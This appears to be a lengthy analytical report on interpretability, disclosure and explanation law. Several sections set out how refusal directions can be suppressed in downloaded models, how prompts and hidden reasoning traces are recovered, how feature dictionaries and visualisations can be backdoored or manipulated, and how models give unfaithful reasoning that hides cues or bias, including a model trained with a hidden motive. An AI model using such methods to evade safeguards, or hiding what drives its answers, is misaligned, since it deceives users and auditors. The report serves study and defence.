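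Later work suggests that describing refusal as a single direction is too simple. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 sets of refusals and found a distinct direction for each. Safety refusals were more similar to one another than to refusals of unclear or impossible requests. But steering a model along any of these directions had much the same effect on how often it refused.

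*Minionese* (2026) describes two further studies from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues (not the team that rebuilt faces) found that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. A model's activations can therefore still mark a request as harmful after a jailbreak has made the model answer it. A company that runs the model could use this signal to block the answer, but someone with a downloaded copy could leave the check out.

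### Recovering a prompt from stored activations

Researchers who study a model's internals often save its activations and may want to share them. These activations can contain the whole prompt, even though they look like anonymous numbers.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different prompts almost never leave a model in exactly the same final state. The proof covers standard language models with almost any parameters that ordinary training could produce. They also searched about five billion pairs of prompts and found none that produced the same state.

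The SIPIT algorithm recovers a prompt from a model's saved states one token at a time. This is possible because the state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point. Someone with the same model can try possible first tokens until one reproduces the first saved state, keep that token, and repeat the process for each later token. If the model's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, a ten-token prompt takes at most 320,000 trials, although there are about 10⁴⁵ possible prompts of that length. SIPIT needs far fewer trials because it uses gradients to test likely tokens first.

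| Model | Prompts tested | Recovered exactly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 100, of 20 tokens each | All | 28 seconds |
| Mistral-7B, compressed | 50, of 10 tokens each | All | About 2 minutes |
| Llama-3.1-8B, compressed | 50, of 10 tokens each | All | About 9 minutes |

The prompts were short, and SIPIT needs the saved state at every position in one layer. The final state alone identifies the prompt in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues left an efficient method for that case to future work. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) used a different search on GPT-2 and concluded that its last-layer states are as sensitive as the original text.

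Adding a little noise to the saved activations may not protect the prompt, because SIPIT still recovers a token if the resulting error is less than half the distance between the two closest candidate states. More noise might hide the prompt, but it might also hide the differences that researchers want to study.

Nikolaou and colleagues argue that storing activations is in effect storing the user's words. If a hospital deleted its patients' messages from a dataset but published the activations that an open-weight model computed from them, anyone could download the model and recover the messages. Activations computed from Wikipedia would not carry this risk, because the text is already public. The attack also doesn't apply directly to a feature dictionary, which holds directions learned from many texts and doesn't include the states for any one prompt.

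A service that withholds its activations can still expose prompts if it returns the probability of each possible next token. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and Morris (2025) used these probabilities over several steps to recover hidden prompts, in one case raising the share recovered exactly from 17% to 60%. In *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) recovered natural prompts of up to 17 tokens from a model's raw output scores, but their attacker also needed white-box access. They note that no method can reliably recover a prompt from a model's output text or scores alone.

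### Why developers hide reasoning traces

Many recent models work through a problem in writing before they answer. This text, called a reasoning trace, may be thousands of tokens long. A user can check the steps, and another developer's model can learn from them how to solve the problem.

The Chinese company DeepSeek showed in January 2025 that it could train smaller open-weight models on the reasoning of its own model, R1. According to its paper *DeepSeek-R1*, R1 helped produce about 800,000 training examples, most of which contained reasoning. A model with 32 billion parameters trained on these examples solved 72.6% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition. The same starting model solved 47.0% when DeepSeek instead trained it by trial and error.

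Most people copy language models by distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). DeepSeek published R1's reasoning traces and allowed others to train models on them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hide the traces of their leading models and show users a summary or nothing, partly to stop competitors from copying the models and partly because traces can contain private or harmful information.

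Hiding a trace also prevents people from seeing which of their data it contains. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) found a flaw that let users recover hidden traces from all three companies. After reporting it, they could no longer recover the traces. While the flaw still worked, they examined 6,708 sessions that people had shared publicly with the encrypted traces still attached. In 4.9% of these sessions, the traces contained at least one sensitive item, such as a password or an access key.

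When asked to remove private details from a session, the model sometimes listed them in its hidden reasoning as it worked out what to delete. The user could then check the visible text, find nothing private and share a file that still contained the details. In real users' sessions, 64 of the 704 sensitive items appeared nowhere in the visible conversation. Panfilov and colleagues couldn't compare the recovered traces with the originals, but the lengths of the recovered traces closely matched the token counts that the companies use for billing.

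### Whether summaries prevent copying

In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) tested whether a developer can prevent others from copying a model's reasoning by showing only a summary of it. They trained a second model to expand answers and summaries into full reasoning traces, using examples from R1, whose traces are public. They then applied it to 10,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini and trained a student model on the resulting traces. Collecting the answers and summaries cost about $173.

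The table shows the scores of one student, a Qwen model with seven billion parameters, on a mathematics test (MATH500) and a test of mathematics, physics and chemistry (JEEBench).

| What the student trained on | MATH500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 71.2% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4% | 27.6% |
| Its answers and summaries | 19.8% | 1.6% |
| Traces rebuilt from its answers | 71.8% | 41.6% |
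| Traces rebuilt from its answers and summaries | 76.0% | 43.7% |
| R1's own traces and answers | 72.2% | 43.7% |

Training directly on the summaries made the student model much worse, but training on the rebuilt traces improved it. The summaries contributed little to this improvement. A student trained on traces rebuilt without them scored 4.2 percentage points lower on the first test and 2.1 lower on the second. Oksuz and colleagues call this difference the marginal leakage from the summaries. A developer who stopped showing the summaries would remove only this part of the benefit.

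The last row casts doubt on how much the student learned from GPT-5.4 mini. R1's public traces worked as well as the rebuilt traces on JEEBench and only 3.8 points worse on MATH500. For a second student, a Llama model, R1's traces worked better on both tests. R1 and GPT-5.4 mini are about equally good at these problems, so someone copying GPT-5.4 mini had little to gain from its hidden reasoning.

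Rebuilding helped more when the copier's own reasoning model was much weaker than the teacher. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a small version of R1, which scored 32.6% on JEEBench, compared with 85.1% for GPT-5.4 mini. The Qwen student scored 31.6% when trained on traces rebuilt with the small model's help and 19.7% when trained on the small model's own traces. Zhang and colleagues say such gaps between copier and teacher are common.

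### Showing a trace that is hard to learn from

Summaries also prevent honest users from checking the model's reasoning steps. To avoid this, *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that keeps the content of the trace but changes its form. The method removes the passages in which the model talks to itself and reorders its intermediate conclusions. People can still follow the result, but student models of several sizes and types learned less from it.

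*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports a large effect from another way of rewriting traces. A Llama student with three billion parameters scored 57.7% on school mathematics problems after training on the original traces, 8.6% after training on rewritten ones and 5.2% after training on answers alone. A copier who noticed the rewriting would therefore gain nothing by discarding the traces and training only on the answers.

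Answers alone are a poor baseline, however, because training on them can make a student worse than it was before. When Zhang and colleagues used R1 as the teacher, their Qwen student's MATH500 score fell from 71.2% to 61.0% after training on answers and rose only to 72.2% after training on R1's real traces. Measured against the answers, the traces were worth 11 points. Measured against leaving the student alone, they were worth one. (On JEEBench, the real traces raised its score from 28.3% to 43.7%, so they did teach it something.)

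Zhang and colleagues also point out that a copier can ignore a rewritten trace and build a new one from the answer. Rewriting can't prevent that as long as the answers are correct.

### The distillation dispute of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused several competitors of distilling its models on a large scale. In September, three US security agencies made a similar accusation against DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). According to the agencies, these companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models, used intermediaries to get around regional restrictions, and broken the American companies' terms of use. The agencies listed extracting reasoning as one of the tactics.

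China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless. It described distillation as a common and neutral technique, said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026). The foreign ministry dismissed the claims as "unfounded accusations and smears" (Stan, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, 2026).

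The two sides partly addressed different issues. The US agencies accept distillation as a legitimate technique but object to how the companies got access and how much they took. The commerce ministry defended distillation in general, and Xinhua's report of its statement doesn't mention the alleged use of intermediaries.

Some details in the advisory are also hard to reconcile. It lists models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. Two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after mid-2025 and months after R1's first release. DeepSeek updated both R1 and V3 later, so the underlying claim may be right even if the dates are wrong.

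Panfilov and colleagues gave Moonshot's Kimi-K3 the opening words of a hidden trace from Claude Opus 4.8. Kimi-K3's reasoning and answers became more like Claude's, and some answers were almost identical. This could have happened because Moonshot trained Kimi-K3 on Claude's outputs, or because Kimi-K3 learned Claude's style from text that other people had posted online. Panfilov and colleagues call the analysis exploratory.

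Reports in November suggested that distillation was widespread but getting harder. For *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated ways of training on American models' output. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that Z.AI's next flagship model was late, which one anonymous source attributed partly to better safeguards against distillation. Z.AI had just released a smaller model that it says performs as well as much larger ones.

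None of this evidence separates the effect of reasoning traces from the effect of ordinary answers. The agencies list legal work, creative writing and question answering among the extracted capabilities, and a student model can learn all of these partly from answers. Hiding traces would therefore protect only part of what the American companies want to protect.

*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since restricted changes to a conversation's history and separated its models from one another more strictly. The US agencies recommend that companies go further and subtly alter responses when they suspect distillation. A wrongly suspected customer would then get worse answers, and perhaps misleading reasons for them, without knowing it.

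In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic warns that copies are unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards. Even safeguards that survive might make little difference if the copier releases the copy's weights, because anyone who downloads them could suppress the copy's refusals.

### Reasons that leave out what drove the answer

A reasoning trace is useful for copying a model if a student model can learn to solve problems from it, even if the trace doesn't describe how the original model reached its answer. A user who relies on the trace as an explanation needs it to be faithful, meaning that it reflects what produced the answer.

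In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) showed that a model's written reasoning can omit what influenced its answer. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 misleading cues, such as a remark that the user thought a certain answer was right, or worked examples in which the answer was always "(A)". The cues lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points. The models wrote plausible arguments for the wrong answers and almost never mentioned the cue.

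They also tested models for social bias by asking which of two people had probably done something wrong. Each question contained weak evidence about both people, and a second version swapped the evidence between them. A model that relied on the evidence should have changed its answer. The models often chose the same person both times, in line with a stereotype, and cited whichever piece of evidence supported that choice.

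Newer models that produce long reasoning traces can also leave out what influenced their answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. The questions were easy enough that the models may not have needed to write out their reasoning. Traces may leave out less on harder problems, where a model needs the trace to reach the answer.

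Unfaithful reasoning is also less common when the prompt contains no planted hint. Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and whether the second is longer than the first. Some models answered "yes" to both and argued for each answer. By their measure, GPT-4o-mini gave unfaithful reasoning for 13% of pairs, R1 for 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on for 0.04%.

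A language model's written reasoning can fail to reveal bias in its decisions about people. Karvonen and Marks (2025) had language models choose job applicants to interview. When they added realistic details about the employer, the models favoured Black and female applicants, with interview rates differing by up to 12 percentage points between groups. The models' choices still differed by race when the only clue to it was something like the name of a college, and their written reasoning didn't mention this. The researchers then found directions linked to race and sex in the models' activations. Neutralising these directions reduced the gaps to below 2.5 percentage points, so the kind of knowledge that attackers use to suppress refusals can also make decisions fairer.

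A summary of a reasoning trace can leave out even more. The traces that Panfilov and colleagues recovered were more detailed than the summaries users saw. Publishing the full traces wouldn't always help, because some of the GPT-5 reasoning they recovered was barely legible.

### Unfaithful or falsified

An explanation is unfaithful if it doesn't match what produced the answer, and it is also falsified if someone deliberately caused the mismatch. The experiments by Turpin, Chen, and Karvonen and Marks show unfaithful reasoning, but none suggests that a developer intended it.

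Suppose a lender uses a language model to decide on loans and write letters to applicants. An auditor submits the same application twice, once from a man and once from a woman. The model approves the man and refuses the woman, and its letter to her gives her two years in the job as the reason. The man had also been in his job for two years, so the letter leaves out the reason for the difference. If the same thing happens across many pairs, the auditor can rule out chance.

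The test would give the same result whether training had led the model to omit sex from the letters or the lender had told it never to mention sex. To show that the lender falsified the letters, the auditor would need other evidence, such as the system prompt, the training examples or staff emails. The letter misleads the refused woman either way, so an auditor who only wants to know whether applicants can rely on the letters doesn't have to determine the lender's intent.

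### Falsifying what researchers see inside a model

People can also falsify explanations of a model's internals. Feature visualisation, a method for image models, starts with random noise and adjusts it until a chosen unit in the network responds as strongly as possible. Researchers take the resulting picture as a sign of what the unit detects.

*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) showed how to manipulate feature visualisations, the pictures used to show what a unit in a network responds to. The method resembles the scaffold that fools LIME and SHAP. Visualisations look unlike natural photographs, so a network can treat the two differently. The paper added a small circuit that left the unit's response to photographs unchanged but controlled its response during visualisation. A researcher would see an arbitrary picture, while the network continued to classify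 photographs as before.

This required control of the network, so it is a deliberate falsification. But Geirhos and colleagues found that ordinary networks also process visualisations and photographs along largely different paths, so even an honest developer's visualisation may be a poor guide to what a unit does with real images.

For language models, researchers more often use feature dictionaries, trained with a method called a sparse autoencoder. A feature typically counts as active only when its strength passes a threshold. If the threshold is 0.50 and a feature has a strength of 0.51, a drop of 0.02 switches it off, even though the model's activations have hardly changed. An attacker can look for changes to the prompt that switch off a chosen feature in this way.

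In *Interpretability Illusions with Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) found that small changes to the input altered which concepts the dictionary identified in most of the settings they tested, with little effect on the language model itself. The person who writes the prompt can therefore mislead someone reading the explanation without changing the model or the dictionary. Ahlers and colleagues showed that the dictionary's publisher can also plant a back door in it.

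An inactive feature for deception, for example, doesn't by itself show that the model is being honest. An auditor can reword the prompt and check whether the feature stays inactive, or train a second dictionary herself if she has white-box access. She can also strengthen or suppress the feature and see whether the model's behaviour changes as the label would lead her to expect. This tests whether the label fits, but it doesn't show that the feature is active every time the behaviour occurs.

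## Deciding what to publish and what to withhold

People who study or run AI models must decide whether to publish findings, such as the discovery that refusal depends largely on one direction. They must decide separately whether to release artefacts, such as feature dictionaries or stored activations, and whether to run a service that explains individual decisions, as the lender does.

| Disclosure | Who receives it | Can the owner take it back? |
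|---|---|---|
| Finding | Anyone who reads about it | No, because readers can repeat the work from memory |
| Artefact | Anyone who downloads it | Only by stopping new downloads |
| Explanation service | People who send queries | Yes, apart from explanations already sent |

Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* (2024) announced a service that let customers find and adjust features inside an open-weight model. Goodfire, which builds interpretability tools, also released the feature dictionary. It retired the service in February 2026, but Neuronpedia still listed the dictionary months later.

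### The case for keeping a finding secret

The case for keeping a finding secret holds only if the finding helps attackers, they wouldn't soon discover it themselves, and defenders would gain less from it than attackers would. If attackers are about to discover it anyway, for example, secrecy mainly keeps it from defenders.

The fullest public debate on this question began with a different danger, that studying the computations inside neural networks might do more to make AI powerful than to make it safe (*Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, Hobbhahn and Chan, 2023). The same premises apply here, except that the concern in that debate was developers racing to build stronger models rather than attackers.

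Hobbhahn and Chan found no general answer to whether interpretability findings should be published. A finding could directly suggest a better model design, inspire someone else to invent one, or give engineers a tool that speeds up their experiments. Hobbhahn and Chan knew of two papers on more capable models that had drawn on interpretability work. They recommended showing risky findings to a small group of trusted people first and publishing the rest widely. They considered general insights into how networks work riskier than methods for detecting something in a particular model. They also expected a few publications to have most of the impact, so a run of harmless minor papers is weak evidence that a major one would be harmless.

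Chan questioned the first premise early on, in a reply to *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*. He wrote that, as far as he knew, no advance credited to interpretability had lasted as models grew. He added that this didn't justify publishing everything, because a single lasting advance could matter a great deal. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* argues that studies of attention, the mechanism by which language models relate words to one another, have led to many fundamental improvements. The two positions differ partly because that essay also counts informal analysis as interpretability.

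More recent evidence shows that interpretability can improve models in limited ways. In *Qwen-Scope* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba used feature dictionaries to study why their models sometimes slipped into the wrong language. A feature linked to that language became more active just before the switch. Training the models to keep such features less active cut the number of slips by more than half in 10 of 12 tests. But the slips had affected fewer than 1% of answers before this training, so it fixed a rare fault and didn't produce a more powerful kind of model.

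The replies to Hobbhahn and Chan disagreed most about the third premise. One argued that publishing helps interpretability more than it helps work on making models more capable, because far fewer people work on interpretability. But the larger field can read the findings too, so this holds only if interpretability researchers make much better use of each one. Another argued that nobody can separate the two kinds of progress, just as quantum mechanics doesn't divide into one branch for reactors and another for bombs.

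James Payor thought that researchers overestimated the benefits of publishing and should keep more of their work within groups they trust. A critic answered that this might suit a single big insight but not software tools, which improve because thousands of people use them, complain about them and fix them. Stephen Casper and the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda argued that if a project is too dangerous to publish, it is often better not to do it at all.

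### The case for openness

Publishing lets other researchers find mistakes. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same model behaviour. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their methods made their results impossible to compare. If the first team had kept its work private, nobody would have known about the conflict.

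Interpretability tools can also help auditors. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that turns a model's activations into readable text. Anthropic tested the method on a version of Claude trained to have a hidden motive. An auditor with the new tool identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for an auditor with other interpretability tools. The tool sometimes invents details, so Anthropic checks its findings by other methods.

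An overall safety score can overstate the benefits to defenders. Deng and colleagues looked for safety-related features that their training examples rarely activated, then had another model write examples that activated them. Using these for half of 8,000 safety examples raised a model's safety score from 71.75% to 77.75%. All of the improvement came from the model refusing fewer harmless requests, 20.5% instead of 34.5%. Harmful requests succeeded slightly more often, 24% of the time instead of 22%.

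Publishing is also easier to justify when a model's weights are public, because outsiders can then make their own artefacts. Neuronpedia lists dictionaries that independent researchers have made for models from several developers. Kroonen AI's *Sparse Autoencoder for Qwen 3.5 9B* (2026) reports collecting the data and training a dictionary for one of Alibaba's models in about four hours, so withholding a similar dictionary would delay a competent attacker only by hours.

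The argument is weaker for larger releases. To make the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries, McDougall and colleagues stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over a trillion parameters in total. Few attackers could repeat that, but an attacker interested in one behaviour might need only one layer of one model. Researchers who want to trace a behaviour through every layer have more use for the full set.

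### What companies release, and why

Google's stated aim in releasing Gemma Scope 2 was to help outside researchers audit models and study problems such as jailbreaks and false statements.

Anthropic has published findings about Claude, including signs that it recognised a coding test as a test on 26% of the problems. But it released trained versions of its text-producing tool only for open models, so that other researchers could try the method. One possible reason for withholding Claude's version is that the part of the tool that writes the explanations is a modified copy of the model being explained, so releasing it would come close to releasing Claude itself.

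Goodfire removed harmful features before letting anyone use its dictionaries. It reported removing about 30% of the features for one Llama model and 3.5% for a larger one, but those figures include features that never became active. It also argued that publishing dictionaries added little to dangers such as biological weapons, because the open-weight models of the time weren't capable enough. That argument was about the models of 2024, so a company releasing a dictionary for a stronger model would need to reassess the danger.

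McGrath's *Our Approach to Safety at Goodfire* lists two other precautions. The company filtered customers' inputs to its service and the outputs they received, and it let safety researchers apply to see the removed features. Filtering doesn't prevent misuse of a downloaded dictionary. Deleting a feature from the dictionary also doesn't delete it from the model, so anyone with the weights could train a new dictionary and might find the feature again.

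Alibaba relies partly on terms of use. Its Qwen model team forbids using the Qwen-Scope dictionaries "to interfere with model capabilities" for purposes other than scientific research. Yet Alibaba Cloud promotes the same release as a way to control models' answers and improve their training. This may leave honest companies unsure which uses are allowed, and anonymous attackers can ignore the terms anyway.

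### Testing the arguments on known cases

Publishing the refusal direction saved attackers effort, but anyone able to use it could already remove refusals by training the model further. Publication also gave developers evidence of how easily someone could disable this safeguard, which they need when deciding whether to release a model's weights.

Publishing a feature dictionary adds less to an attacker's abilities than it might seem to. An attacker needs the model's weights to read or change its activations with the dictionary, and anyone who has the weights can also make a dictionary. If the weights are secret, a published dictionary would still disclose some of the model's design, such as the number of values in each layer, and would become more useful if the weights leaked.

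The case for withholding is much stronger for stored activations from private conversations, such as a hospital's. An attacker can recover messages from them that the model alone wouldn't reveal, while researchers can often use activations from public text instead. All three premises therefore hold. Public weights increase the danger here rather than making secrecy pointless.

Tests for catching dishonest models or companies need a different compromise. Hobbhahn and Chan warned that developers might train models to pass a published test for deception, and that future models might read about the test. Companies can likewise prepare for a fairness audit if they know its method. But if auditors keep the whole method secret, nobody else can find its flaws. An auditor can often publish the method and keep only the random choices secret, such as which applicants' records she will request.

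### Matching controls to the way attackers get explanations

A company that runs an explanation service can change what it discloses and to whom, so it has more options than publishing or withholding. Oksuz and colleagues conclude that no single defence covers all five paths by which attackers obtain explanations. The table adapts their recommendations to the lender and lists the drawbacks of each control for the people the lender serves.

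| How the attacker gets the explanation | Main control | What remains possible | Cost to the person entitled to an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service releases it | Less precise explanations and query limits | Copying the model from its predictions, or using several accounts | Vaguer advice and fewer chances to compare options |
| The attacker derives it | Decisions without scores, and limits on all queries | Slower copying from decisions alone | No indication of how close they came to approval |
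| Someone leaks another person's report | Restricted access, encryption and deletion | Leaks from the applicant's own copy | Difficulty getting the report later or sharing it with an adviser |
| An insider takes it | Access only for staff and auditors who need it | Abuse by people with permission | Less outside scrutiny if the rules exclude auditors |
| The owner publishes it for everyone | Leakage tests before release | New attacks on copies already downloaded | A delayed or less accurate account of the model |

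Making explanations less precise can inconvenience honest applicants more than attackers. Suppose the lender rounds income targets up to the next £10,000. It tells the applicant on £30,000 to aim for £50,000, although £45,000 would be enough. An attacker who knows the rounding rule can tell that the cut-off lies between £40,000 and £50,000. They can then find it to within £1,000 with four more applications, each halving the range. An honest applicant whose salary rises to £47,000 may not reapply, although the lender would now approve the loan.

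Adding random noise is also less effective if the lender draws new noise for every request, because an attacker can submit the same record repeatedly and average the results. Averaging 100 explanations would reduce a typical error of £4,000 to about £400. The lender can prevent this by saving the first explanation and returning it each time, but it then has another sensitive record to protect.

Query limits restrict both methods, provided they cover ordinary applications as well as explanations. The limits work only if one person can't open many accounts, so the lender has to check identities, which can exclude people who lack the right documents. Limits may also hinder applicants who have good reason to ask several questions, such as someone deciding whether to reduce their debt or wait for a pay rise. The lender could offer them a few different changes at once, but such varied counterfactuals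 also make the model easier to copy.

A less detailed explanation can serve some readers just as well. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* notes that ordinary users find feature scores difficult to understand, even though researchers find them useful. Telling a loan applicant one change they could realistically make may help them more than a full SHAP report, and it discloses less about the model. But it is much less useful to an auditor checking whether the lender treats groups differently.

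Tiered access addresses this by giving different people different amounts of detail. The lender could tell applicants a change they could act on, and give auditors full attributions or access to the model's internals. Goodfire decided for itself which safety researchers could see the features it had removed. A lender with the same power over audits could turn away its critics, so it would be better for an independent body to choose the auditors. Each auditor with a full copy of the information also adds another place it could leak from.

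Protecting stored reports requires a similar balance. Deleting a report quickly limits what a thief can steal, but the applicant may need it to challenge the decision. The lender could keep the report until the deadline for a challenge has passed, and let the applicant keep a copy for longer, for example to show an adviser.

The leakage test for a surrogate should compare it with the original model, report results for unusual people separately, and include whatever else the lender already discloses. A company publishing a feature dictionary should check any text it displays with the features. McDougall and colleagues provide a public demo that shows fragments of text alongside the features they activate. If a company made such a display from its customers' conversations, the fragments could identify people.

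If a surrogate fails the test, the lender can either simplify it, which makes it somewhat less faithful to the model, or keep it on its own computers and answer questions about it. Hosting the surrogate lets the lender withdraw it if someone finds a new attack. But applicants and their advisers then can't study it offline, and have to trust the lender to give everyone answers from the same surrogate.

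## Where law and audit practice rely on explanations

The law gives some refused loan applicants a right to reasons, so a lender can't always choose how much to explain. In the European Union and the United States, the company responsible for the decision writes the explanation. Outsiders usually check it only after someone complains.

### The right to know what the company "actually applied"

Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes a fully automated decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Lawyers had long disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed that it does.

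The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a woman in Austria a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment company, had automatically scored her as a poor risk. The company told her it had given certain facts about her equal weight, and claimed trade secrecy for everything else. But the score it sent her indicated very good credit. The Vienna court handling the case saw clear signs that the information she received contradicted the profiling that had led to the refusal.

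The Vienna court's expert thought the woman the company had scored needed the data about her, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different people received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

The Court of Justice required less detail. The company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it "actually applied". Sending a complex formula isn't enough, because most people couldn't understand it. Companies don't necessarily have to disclose the full algorithm. The Court suggested it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

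That is close to a counterfactual explanation, which can be true but incomplete. The lender could correctly tell a woman earning £30,000 that she would have got the loan with an income of £45,000, without mentioning that it approved a man who also earned £30,000.

If the lender fairwashes its decision by giving her a rule from a surrogate that reaches the same decision for different reasons, it hasn't described the procedure "actually applied". But she can't discover this from the explanation alone. The Vienna court had asked whether the information must be full enough for her to check its accuracy, and the Court of Justice didn't require this.

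### Trade secrets go to a court or regulator

Austrian law generally denied people access to information if disclosing it would compromise a trade secret. The Court of Justice ruled that the GDPR doesn't allow such a blanket exclusion. A company that claims secrecy must give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The same applies if an explanation would reveal other people's personal data.

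An independent authority or court may therefore see the real formula even if the applicant never does. Data protection authorities can also demand any information they need for an investigation, and their staff have a duty of secrecy. However, the ruling requires the authority or court to balance interests when a company claims secrecy, not to check every explanation against the model. A lender that sent a plausible but false explanation without mentioning trade secrets wouldn't trigger this procedure.

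### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right covers only fully automated decisions, so a lender might avoid it by having an employee make the final decision. Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* covers decisions that a company bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, even if a person makes them. If such a decision seriously affects someone, the company must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Leaseurope, a leasing industry trade association, notes that systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

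The duty falls on the lender that uses the system, even if the lender bought it from another company. It may then have to rely on the seller's account of how the model works, and could pass on a false explanation without knowing it.

Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus then delayed parts of the AI Act, including many of its requirements for high-risk systems. *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), a guide by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, explains that the amendments left the general start date unchanged and postponed only specific duties and the rules for certain kinds of system. The main rules for high-risk systems are in a different chapter from Article 86, so going by the wording, the right in Article 86 appears to apply already. A company could still argue that the right has no practical effect until the delayed rules apply.

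The European Commission had proposed delaying those rules until technical standards were ready, with a final deadline of 2 December 2027 for systems such as credit scoring. The European Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* (2026) records a grace period for the separate duty to tell people that a high-risk system is involved in a decision about them. Some people may therefore have a right to an explanation without knowing they can ask for one.

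### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits American lenders from discriminating by race, sex and several other characteristics. It also entitles applicants who are refused credit to specific reasons, and a lender can't just say that their score was too low.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes Regulation B, which implements the Act, and publishes an official commentary on it. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered. The lender may not leave out a principal reason, but it needn't say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". According to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

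Lenders can choose how to identify the principal reasons. One approved method compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants. Another compares them with the average for applicants who only just passed. Suppose people who just passed the lender's cut-off of 70 earn £35,000, owe £5,000 and have three years in their jobs, on average. The applicant who scored 40 falls short as follows:

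| Factor | Points below the average applicant | Points below those who just passed |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 10 |
| Debt | 6 | 15 |
| Years in current job | 20 | 5 |

The first column contains the SHAP values from the lender's earlier report, without their minus signs. A lender that gives two reasons would name income and time in the job under the first method, but debt and income under the second. Both answers are accurate, but they would lead the applicant to work on different things. As with SHAP, the result depends on the people chosen for comparison.

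### The withdrawn guidance on complex models

In *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), the CFPB told lenders that having a model too complex to explain didn't excuse them from giving accurate reasons, and that they couldn't use a model that prevented them from doing so. It added in a note that lenders using after-the-fact explanation methods, which would include LIME and SHAP, must be able to check that the results are accurate, and warned that this might be impossible for some models. The CFPB considered in a second document (2023) whether lenders could choose a reason from a sample form when none of the listed reasons was accurate.

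The agency withdrew both documents on 12 May 2025, according to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*. They were among dozens it withdrew that day. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the agency said it would issue guidance only when necessary and when doing so reduced the burden on companies. It also said it was reducing its enforcement to what the law required. It described the withdrawals as "not necessarily final".

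Lenders still have to give accurate and specific reasons, because the Act and Regulation B require them. But the agency no longer explicitly warns lenders to validate the explanation methods they use. An agency that enforces less is also less likely to discover that a lender's reasons are false.

A 2026 change to Regulation B may matter more. Under the regulation's previous "effects test", a practice could be unlawful because it harmed one group disproportionately, even if the lender hadn't intended to discriminate. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* reports that a rule issued on 22 April 2026 removed the test and stated that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't recognise this kind of liability. The rule took effect on 21 July. Fair-housing groups and others have challenged it in court, and Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that the two sides will file arguments until 12 January 2027.

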